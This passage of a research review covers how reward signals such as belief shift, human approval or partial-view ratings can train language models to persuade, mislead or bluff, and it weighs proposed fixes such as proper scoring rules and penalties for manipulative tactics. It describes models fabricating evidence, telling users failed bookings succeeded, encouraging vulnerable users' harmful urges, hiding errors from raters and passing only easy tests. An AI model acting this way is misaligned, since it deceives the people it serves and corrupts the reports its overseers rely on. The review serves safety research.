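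So being false doesn't seem to make a claim more or less persuasive to people. This is less reassuring than the word "by-product" suggests, because a sender that runs out of true claims and invents five more would gain about 1.5 points at the average rate. An outcome-only reward would reinforce the invented claims even though true ones would have worked just as well.

### Why the simulated juror looked different

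In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues found that fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief. At least three differences could explain why the human studies found no such advantage for inaccuracy.

The most important confounder is probably the supply of true claims. A model arguing about housing policy can draw on thousands of real facts, but a prosecutor with a handful of testimonies can't make many more claims without inventing them. An analysis could therefore attribute to fabrication an effect that comes from the number of claims. Wei and colleagues didn't adjust for that number, so their correlations can't separate the two effects.

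The methods also differ in how strongly they select for what the reward model favors. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains an invented document, and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. Picking the best of 12 drafts raises the share of such messages from 0.1% to about 1.2%. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the sender and samples from the updated version, so its effects compound. If each of 100 training steps multiplied the odds of inventing a document by 1.1, the share would rise from 0.1% to about 93%. The small loss of accuracy from best-of-12 selection therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning with human listeners would also reduce accuracy only slightly.

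The third difference is that the listeners are people, but this seems to explain less than one might expect. The correlation of 0.05 suggests that in conversation, at least on policy questions, people mostly don't notice the inventions that a credulous model accepts. They might still reject an obvious anachronism, such as a surveillance video in a Victorian courtroom.

The human and simulated studies differ in all these ways at once, so how much each difference matters is a judgement call. They also measured slightly different outcomes. The fact-checks in the human studies tested whether a claim was accurate, while the courtroom auditor checked whether the sender's evidence supported it.

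### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The political experiments mostly concern opinions, which can't themselves be checked. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares persuasion towards the truth with persuasion away from it. For the study, 3,996 Americans were asked to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

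In the first study the model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. In the second it was the standard version. The third used the standard version again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The truth advantage in the table is the fall in belief minus the rise:

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for / against |
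|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

The first two truth advantages are not significantly different from zero, so they give little support to the hope that true claims are easier to argue for, at least when the sender may lie. The third study supports that hope only for senders who have to argue honestly.

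When instructed to be truthful, the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. For the overall rise to be 4.6 points, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by nearly 8, compared with 11.9 in the second study. By this rough calculation, slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the model failing to argue its side.

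Even under the instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief in the conspiracy by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would make them unremarkable.

It is also unclear whether models would keep following such an instruction after training on belief change. The Old Bailey senders were told to be honest too, but reinforcement learning taught them to invent evidence. Costello and colleagues didn't train their models on belief change, so the models weren't rewarded for ignoring the instruction.

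#### Large shifts and corrections

In the first study, arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more in the intended direction, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The averages don't show this difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind.

The scale may explain part of this. Belief started at 55 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the starting beliefs were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of participants began above 60 and could not have risen by 40 points, while only about a tenth began below 40 and could not have fallen that far. Among those who had room to move, the difference is smaller but remains, at very roughly 18% and 10%.

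The shape of the distribution matters for the choice of reward. A reward for belief shift depends on the average change, so it would have been about equal for the two kinds of argument. A reward for squared movement gives extra weight to large changes, so it would probably have been higher for arguments against the theory.

Corrections worked well. Right after the conversations promoting a theory, participants learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. In the first study this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. But someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get such a correction, and if a sender is scored at the end of the conversation, a later correction doesn't lower its score.

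#### Different models, and what people would post

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models at the time, with their normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
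| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Not given separately | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory. So a model's earlier training can strongly affect what it does when told to mislead, though this result doesn't show what would happen if the model were rewarded for promoting the theory.

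Among the three models that followed their instructions, those with a smaller share of false claims raised belief more. Claude had the smallest share and Gemini the largest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier finding that falsehood itself adds little to persuasion.

Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. In conversations where the model argued its assigned side, arguing against the theory had roughly three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation.

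If that is right, the reward for the same conversations would depend on what the developer asks the listener. Both sides would have earned about the same reward if listeners were asked what they privately believed, but the honest side would have earned more if they were asked what they would post. The posts were hypothetical, though, and a sender trained on such a measure might also learn to make people feel safe about posting, whether or not they should.

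### Approval as a reward for belief

Approval, whether it comes from people or from AI judges, also rewards a model for changing beliefs when the rater can't check the answer.

The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, with bonuses for accuracy. These evaluators had three minutes for a question about a story of some 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and ten minutes for a program.

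Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. When the reward came from a model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

Wen and colleagues describe how the outputs misled people. The question-answering model learned to make up quotations or pick them selectively, and to build arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled the simple tests that evaluators wrote. It learned to write programs that passed these tests but failed harder ones, and its code became less readable.

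Later scrutiny of the code behind the question-answering experiment showed that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It couldn't tell which answer was correct, so it could only reward what sounded right. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which nearly nine times out of ten didn't contain enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to be right, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

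Other researchers repeated one of the two question-answering set-ups with the full story, a newer model and revised prompts, and accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the training code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

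A fair defense of the original design is that real raters often can't check a long document either. But under that defense, the experiment shows what a model may learn from a judge who lacks the evidence, as the Old Bailey experiments do. Wen and colleagues originally argued that it showed what standard training normally produces.

### Learning which users to mislead

A sender rated by ordinary users has another opportunity, because it can learn something about the rater from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

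In one setting, the model tries to book a flight or something similar and the booking system returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to react badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Approval clearly acts as a reward for belief here, since the user is pleased only because they think they have a ticket.

In another setting, users ask a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs again. Some users give high ratings when it encourages them to act on the urge, and others prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users favoured encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such rare behaviour is easy to miss, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these users.

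Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Mixing in general safety training improved the therapist model's scores on standard tests but didn't make it much less harmful.

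The users were language models instructed to give this kind of feedback, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for misleading them. They do show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such people if they exist. Political persuasion seems to offer less opportunity for this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model or its reward model personal information about the listener increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average.

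### Raters who see only part of what happened

The failed booking is an example of a general problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically. A rater compares two pieces of work but sees only part of each, such as a log file, and rewards the one she believes is better. Training therefore maximises how good the work looks to her on average, which may differ from how good it is.

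Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented for illustration. A working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. The rater always sees when it has worked, but when the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried.

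If the agent shows its errors, the average value is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, both in reality and in the rater's eyes. If it hides them, the real average is (6 − 6)/2 = 0. But let *p* be the rater's probability, on seeing an empty log, that the agent is hiding a failure. She then values the empty log at −6*p*, so hiding errors appears to be worth

(6 − 6*p*)/2 = 3 − 3*p*

This exceeds 1 whenever *p* is below 2/3. A rater with *p* = 0.2 would value hiding errors at 2.4 and train the agent to do it.

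If the rater knew that the agent always hid its errors, *p* would be 1, and the rater would judge hiding to be exactly as bad as it is. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, apparent value equals real value when the rater knows the agent's policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian juror met these conditions, but a real rater is unlikely to.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If the rater assumes that a quiet log means the agent did nothing, the agent will get a better rating by producing a long log she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training on her feedback produces a policy that isn't actually the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared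 with the best one.

They also tried fitting the reward while accounting for what the rater could see and what she believed. In three of four small test cases, this recovered the best policy where ordinary training had not. In the fourth, her feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes when she sees each log, which would be very hard to establish for a real person.

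### What newer work adds about approval

The 2024 work relied on simulated users, theoretical raters and an experiment with a compromised reward model. The more recent experiments on people measured approval, though they weren't designed to study it. In the first two studies by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories more highly than the one that argued against them. In the first study, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other model's, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. Training on those ratings would have favoured the misleading model.

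Costello and colleagues point out a confounding factor in this comparison. Participants had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the model that misled them was also the one that agreed with them. Participants may have rewarded the agreement rather than the deception.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how human feedback can increase sycophancy, which means agreeing with users in order to please them. The paper notes that earlier evidence for this link is mostly observational, and traces a path from people's comparisons to a biased reward model and then to a model that agrees more often. It proposes a constraint that prevents training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

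Training can turn a small bias in the reward into a much larger bias in the model's answers. At the optimum, the original odds of choosing the higher-reward answer over another are multiplied by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in their rewards and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If agreeing earns 0.2 more than disagreeing and *β* is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time will agree 88% of the time.

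### How far the results carry outside a survey

What happens depends partly on whether the aim is to change what people think or what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed attitudes most weren't those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

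Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. With so few conditions, and fairly similar effects on signing across them, the studies could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result suggests that a sender rewarded for signatures might not learn to make many factual claims, as one rewarded for changing opinions would. It would also have more to gain from people who already agreed, since the effects on behaviour were concentrated among prior supporters.

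The effects on opinion mostly fade. Five to ten months after comparing the AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate study, the AI raised over three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

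People's attention is probably the hardest thing to reproduce outside a survey. The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations in the comparison with experts lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a political chatbot for that long unprompted.

Listeners who leave early could also change what a sender learns. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out before giving their final opinion. Unpaid listeners would leave much more often. If developers scored a sender only on the listeners who stayed, the sender could raise its average reward by driving away the people it was failing to convince.

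## Rewarding the accuracy of the listener's belief

GPT-4o would have earned about as much belief-shift reward for promoting conspiracy theories as for arguing against them, unless it was told to be truthful. The most direct fix is to reward the sender when the listener's belief becomes more accurate and penalize it when the belief becomes less accurate.

### Paying for an improvement

A scoring rule turns a probability and the truth into a number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true answer. A listener that is certain of the truth scores 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the listener's initial and final probabilities for the true answer, the sender's reward is

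score of final belief − score of initial belief = ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀ = ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)

Suppose the listener starts by giving the true answer a probability of 0.6. A sender that raises this to 0.9 gets a reward of ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, while one that lowers it to 0.3 gets about −0.69. If the second sender was arguing for the false answer, a belief-shift reward would have given it 0.3, because the probability of that answer rose from 0.4 to 0.7.

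Rewards given after every message add up to the same total. If a sender first lowers the listener's belief from 0.6 to 0.3 and then raises it to 0.9, it receives −0.69 and then +1.10. The total is again 0.41, so the sender gains nothing by misleading the listener first. The per-message reward of Liu and colleagues adds up in the same way, but it has no term for truth.

With GRPO, subtracting the initial score often makes no difference. If the listener begins every conversation in a group with the same belief, the subtraction changes every reward by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. The subtraction matters when a developer rewards each message separately or pools conversations with different listeners.

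The formula comes from prediction markets. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, under which traders take turns replacing the market's current forecast. Each trader earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, so a trader who leaves the forecast alone earns nothing. *Evidence Markets* (2026) sets out the logarithmic version, which multiplies this difference by a constant *β* to set the stakes. When the payments are summed, the scores in between cancel and the total depends only on the first and last forecasts, so the organiser knows the maximum payout in advance. If the market starts with equal probabilities for *n* answers, the organiser pays at most *β* ln *n*, which is about 0.69*β* for a yes/no question.

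A trader sets the forecast directly, but a sender has to persuade someone else to change it. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to senders. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, who states a probability after each report. Each expert earns the improvement in the supervisor's logarithmic score, and the supervisor earns a reward for accuracy.

Srinivasan and colleagues use this to reward explanations as well as opinions. Suppose two experts each put a claim at 0.8 because they read the same newspaper article. A supervisor who starts at 0.5 and treats the reports as independent will move to 0.94, but one who knows they read the same article will stop at 0.8. Explaining takes effort, though, and an expert may move the supervisor just as far by stating only a number. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without an explanation.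 Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reports and explanations are then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by deviating alone. The proof assumes that everyone reasons by Bayes' rule, and they didn't test the scheme on people or language models.

### What the reward favours

A Bayesian listener's expected belief shift is zero whatever the sender does, but the expected improvement in its score depends on what the sender reveals. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge initially assigns a 0.3 probability to the defendant's guilt. A prosecutor who says nothing earns 0, one who uses the selective investigation that convicts 60% of defendants earns about 0.20 on average, and one who always proves the truth earns about 0.61. The accuracy reward therefore gives the sender a reason to disclose everything, which rewards for belief shift and answer flips did not.

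Often the sender doesn't know the truth either. Suppose it thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and the listener starts at 50%. The sender's expected reward is highest, at 0.08, if it brings the listener to 70%, matching its own uncertainty. If it exaggerates and brings the listener to 99%, its expected reward is −0.70, because it has a 30% chance of being wrong and receiving a large penalty.

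This depends on the scoring rule. If the reward were the change in the listener's probability of the true answer, without the logarithm, the sender would expect 0.08 for bringing the listener to 0.7 and 0.20 for bringing it to 0.99, so the sender would gain by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to state how confident they are in their own answers, proves that the expected reward peaks at the true probability if and only if the rule is proper. The logarithmic score and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error, are both proper.

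Even a proper scoring rule can reward wrong answers as much as correct ones if the sender chooses which answer to put forward. Suppose the score depends on the listener's probability that the sender's answer is right, and that probability starts at 0.5. A sender that offers an obviously wrong answer and lets the listener reject it earns as much as one that proves a correct answer, since the listener ends up equally accurate in both cases. *Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this by adding a reward for correct answers, and proves that a large enough reward prevents the problem if the score is bounded, as the Brier score is but the logarithmic score is not.

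The accuracy reward also works poorly when the sender is assigned a side. An AI prosecutor that has to argue for guilt loses reward if it persuades the juror when the defendant is innocent, so training would teach it to argue badly in those trials. The reward makes more sense for a sender that can choose its conclusion.

### Versions for language models

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a reward fairly close to this one. A model reasons about which of two images people would prefer, and a frozen listener model reads the reasoning without the final answer. The reasoner earns half a point if its answer is right, and up to a quarter of a point more depending on the probability the listener assigns to the correct image. The paper reports better accuracy than a GRPO baseline, including on images unlike those in training.

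However, the listener's part of the reward is not a proper score. It is half the amount by which the listener's probability for the correct answer exceeds 0.5, and zero if the probability is lower. A reasoner that is 70% sure of its answer therefore does best by making the listener certain of it, and this part of the reward is zero whether the listener ends up badly misled or undecided.

Park and colleagues score answers instead of beliefs. In MAPoRL, a verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward for a turn is a weighted average of the verifier's score for its own answer and the scores for everyone's later answers:

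[*V*(own answer) + *γ* × average *V* next turn + *γ*² × average *V* the turn after + …] / (1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …)

*γ* is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later turns count. Suppose *γ* is 1, the agent's answer scores 0.9, and the group's answers in the next turn, which is the last, average 0.5. The agent then earns 0.7. It could have earned more by writing something that helped the others.

Groups of three trained agents became more accurate as they talked, while untrained ones became less accurate. This held even on a type of task the agents hadn't trained on:

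| Trained on, tested on | First turn | Third turn, untrained | Third turn, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, then mathematics | 67.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics, then language inference | 48.2% | 46.8% | 50.7% |

The trained models did no better than before when working alone, so they had presumably learned to make better use of one another's answers. Training models instead to imitate the best conversations of untrained ones lowered accuracy. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of rewarding influence from the effect of rewarding each agent's own revisions, because the reward does both.

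Park and colleagues' separate bonuses for swinging the majority bear on this more directly. They report that a bonus did not help when it went to agents whose own answers were correct. This conclusion seems to come from two swapped column headings in their results. The other entries imply that the net rate of changes from wrong to right after such answers rose from 1.51% to 1.61%, so the bonus may have helped very slightly. Either way, differences this small are weak evidence, and the improvement from all the bonuses together was modest.

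In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of +2*a* when a model's answer changes from wrong to right, −2*a* when it changes from right to wrong, and smaller amounts when it stays the same. They use this reward to train a small network that decides which earlier replies each of three language models reads, not to train a sender.

The reward for repairing a wrong answer and the penalty for breaking a right one need to be about equal. If the reward were 2 and the penalty only 1, the network could gain by breaking and repairing the same answer over and over. Ye and colleagues do set *a* to 1 in the first round of decisions and 1.5 in the second, so breaking a right answer and then repairing it would earn −2 + 3 = 1. But keeping it right in both rounds can earn more, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

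On 100 hard mathematics problems, the network trained with this reward reached 65.2% accuracy. One trained with plain rewards of +1 and −1 reached 64.3%, and an untrained one reached 63.3%. Each figure varied by about three percentage points between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reward caused the improvement. Ye and colleagues also found that, on three benchmarks, the full system scored 1.2 to 2.7 points higher than a system in which every model reads every reply, but the network's design may account for some of that gain.

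### Training the listener as well

An accuracy reward gives the sender an incentive to help the listener, but it reinforces honest argument only if honest argument makes the listener's belief more accurate. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which agents do best if enough of them collaborate. An agent trained with a fixed partner, which collaborated 50% to 70% of the time whatever happened, learned to avoid collaborating. Agents trained together collaborated much more.

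If every training example rewards the listener for resisting a false argument, it can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, without considering the arguments. Training only on corrections it should accept lets it succeed by always giving in. When half the examples call for resisting and half for accepting, either strategy is right only half the time, so the listener has to learn to tell the cases apart to do better.

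Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this with trivia questions. Two small models discussed each question, and at every turn the researchers generated several alternative replies, so that each conversation branched like a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer further along its branches. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

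| Training examples | Ends right after a false argument | Ends right after a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance nearly destroyed this model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't make the model better at holding on to right answers, perhaps because some versions stopped answering questions. In the two smaller models, the same training increased resistance and reduced openness to correction.

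Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied what made an 8-billion-parameter version of the balanced listener change its answer by predicting its decisions from several measurements. The probabilities that the model itself gave to its current answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of the decisions correctly. How confident the messages sounded did not significantly improve the predictions, so a sender would gain little from a confident tone with this listener. But the listener is relying on what it already knows about trivia, and it would have no such knowledge of whether a constable saw a particular defendant climb out of a window.

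Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used a similar method on professional exam questions and on questions about safety. Their framework, DuET-PD, shows the listener three persuasive messages. These argue for a wrong answer if the listener was right at first, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The last column of the table subtracts wrong answers adopted from corrections accepted, which gives a rough truth advantage for Llama-3.1-8B as a listener:

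| Questions and training | Corrections accepted | Wrong answers adopted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, no training | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2.1 |
| Exam, resisting only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 7.8 |
| Exam, both | 89.4% | 73.5% | 15.9 |
| Safety, no training | 71.7% | 94.2% | −22.5 |
| Safety, resisting only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| Safety, both | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56.4 |

Balanced training helped far more on the safety questions than on the exam questions, probably because the model could already answer more of the safety questions. A listener that can't answer a question itself can hardly tell a correction from a deception. Before any persuasion, the model got 72% of the safety questions right and 37% of the exam questions.

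If these differences held up, even an outcome-only reward would favor true claims from a sender arguing before the balanced listener. But Tan and colleagues used messages that GPT-4o-mini had mostly written in advance. They didn't train a sender against this listener, and a trained sender might find weaknesses that fixed messages don't reveal.

#### Telling models about the reward is not enough

A simpler approach is to tell models that only correct answers count. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tried this with groups of small models that discussed questions over two rounds. They drew on research on political surveys, where paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. The prompt assigned a payoff of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and told the models to maximise their payoff. This did not significantly reduce how often the models switched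 from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they switched more often.

This tested only an instruction, because no model's weights changed and no model received a reward. The instruction may also have failed because the analogy with surveys is poor. Someone who gives a partisan answer may know the right one and be willing to give it if paid, whereas a model that abandons a right answer may have been unsure of it. A prompt that Tan and colleagues wrote to encourage caution did a little better, cutting the share of wrong answers adopted from 94% to 81% on safety questions, but only from 97% to 95% on exam questions.

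### True beliefs reached by bad means

When the defendant is guilty, the accuracy reward is still the same for the invented constable as for the real pawnbroker. Both raise the juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.6, which earns ln 6, or about 1.79. If invented evidence is more persuasive than real evidence, inventing it earns a higher reward. For example, a fabricated case that raises the probability to 0.9 would earn 2.20, compared with 1.61 for an honest case that raises it to 0.5.

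Pressure can also correct a listener's belief. Tan and colleagues found that repeating the right answer, with no argument, got open models to accept corrections 84% of the time, compared with 83% for messages that cited evidence. A sender trained to make such listeners' beliefs accurate would gain little by giving evidence. Evidence helped more with the two GPT-4o models, which accepted 78% of corrections after repetition and 86% after evidence.

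This still improves on rewarding belief shift, because the sender no longer gains from leading the listener to a false conclusion. When Wei and colleagues rewarded senders only for the outcome, the senders learned to fabricate evidence whether or not the defendant was guilty. Under an accuracy reward, senders would gain from fabricating evidence only for conclusions they expect to be true.

A developer could also score the listener's beliefs about the evidence. Suppose the fabricated case raises the juror's probability that a constable saw the defendant from 0.05 to 0.95. No constable did, so the juror's probability for the true answer falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and the sender loses 2.94, much more than the 0.59 it gained by fabricating. Scoring these beliefs requires the developer to check each piece of evidence, which is close to penalising fabrication directly.

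Scoring one question also says nothing about whether it was the right question. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of someone deciding whether to replace a software system:

| Outcome | Value | Probability with old system | Probability with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
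| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old system has the higher expected value, 7.60 against 7.45 for the new one. But suppose the adviser reports only the total chance of failure, 30% for the old system and 25% for the new one, and the listener assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely. The new system then looks better, at 7.83 against 7.10, so the listener makes the wrong choice even though both reported probabilities were accurate.

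Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can, in general, give a single adviser a strict incentive to report the simplest set of outcomes that includes everything relevant to the decision. The listener can't tell a harmless simplification from one that hides something important without looking at the details. They also show that a scoring rule can do this with two advisers, if the second gains by adding a detail that changes the decision.

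### When nobody has the right answer

Rewarding accuracy requires knowing the correct answer during training. This is easy for mathematics and trivia, and forecasting questions can be scored once the outcome is known. The Old Bailey trial records are harder to use because they give the jury's verdict, not whether the defendant committed the crime. An AI trained on the verdicts would learn to persuade listeners of what the juries decided, even when the juries were wrong.

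MAPoRL's verifier is a partial substitute, but it learns from questions with known answers, and its mistakes become part of the reward. Park and colleagues trained the verifier and the agents on separate questions to keep the agents from overfitting to it. The agents could still learn to write wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum, a method that needs no answer key. Each member of a group answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Part of a member's reward is higher when their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 60% give an answer that the group expected 40% to give, this part is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The method can reward members for reporting what they really think, but this part of the reward would be the same for a false answer as for a true one if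 both were given by 60% and predicted at 40%.

#### How a reward for correct answers can teach bluffing

A developer can often confirm one answer but not the other. For example, tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. If the developer treats passing the tests as proof that the program works, a sender that convinces a reviewer the program is fine will earn the full reward even if the tests missed a bug. Raising the reviewer's probability that the program works from 0.5 to 0.95 would earn 0.64, while honestly pointing out the missed bug and lowering the probability to 0.05 would lose 2.30.

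Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In their experiments, a model judges programs, with no listener involved. It can answer "correct", which always earns a reward of *b*, or answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earns *r* if the program does fail. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is a bluff. If the model finds an input that exposes the bug with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so GRPO should favour honesty when *pr*/*b* is above 1.

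One of their models had a *p* of 0.735. If the reward for each answer were 1, bluffing would earn 0.265 more on average, even though the model could usually find the bug. Honesty would earn more only if its reward were above about 1.36.

They tested the rule on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the mathematics experiments the safe answer was "I don't know", so claiming ignorance was the equivalent of bluffing. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model giving the safe answer nearly every time, but nearly all runs with *pr*/*b* well below 1 did.

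When *pr*/*b* was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. At 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov compared these with runs that rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate but without checking them. In all of those runs, the model ended up bluffing. So the checking mattered as well as the size of the reward, apparently because it rewarded the model for getting better at finding proof.

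Rewarding honest answers much more heavily creates a different problem. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the logic puzzles, starting with a large reward for honesty and reducing it once the model had improved worked better. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended up 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models given the lower reward from the start.

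The models that collapsed on the easier puzzles apparently still represented the truth internally. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly at least 92% of the time, even though the model now gave nearly all puzzles the same answer.

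## Penalising manipulative tactics

An accuracy reward can still encourage the sender to invent evidence, and it requires the developer to know whether the defendant is guilty. Another approach keeps the belief-shift reward but subtracts a penalty whenever the sender uses a forbidden tactic. The developer then needs to know what evidence the sender had, but not whether the defendant is guilty.

Wei and colleagues tried this in their Old Bailey trials. Leaving out the small bonus for correct formatting, their reward is

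*r* = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × (kinds of misaligned tactic present)

The strategy auditor marks each of the 11 misaligned tactics as present or absent.

### What a charge of 0.3 deters

Wei and colleagues don't work out what this formula implies, but the arithmetic is simple. If the auditor always catches a tactic, using it raises the sender's expected reward only when it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's final belief. If the auditor catches it 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.18, so the tactic only has to add more than that. False alarms lower the threshold further, because honest senders are penalised too. If the auditor also flags 10% of honest conversations, honest senders lose 0.03 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.15.

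The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so a sender penalised four times does worse than one that says nothing. If honest argument would already bring the juror to 0.6, manipulation can raise the sender's reward further only if no more than one kind of tactic is detected.

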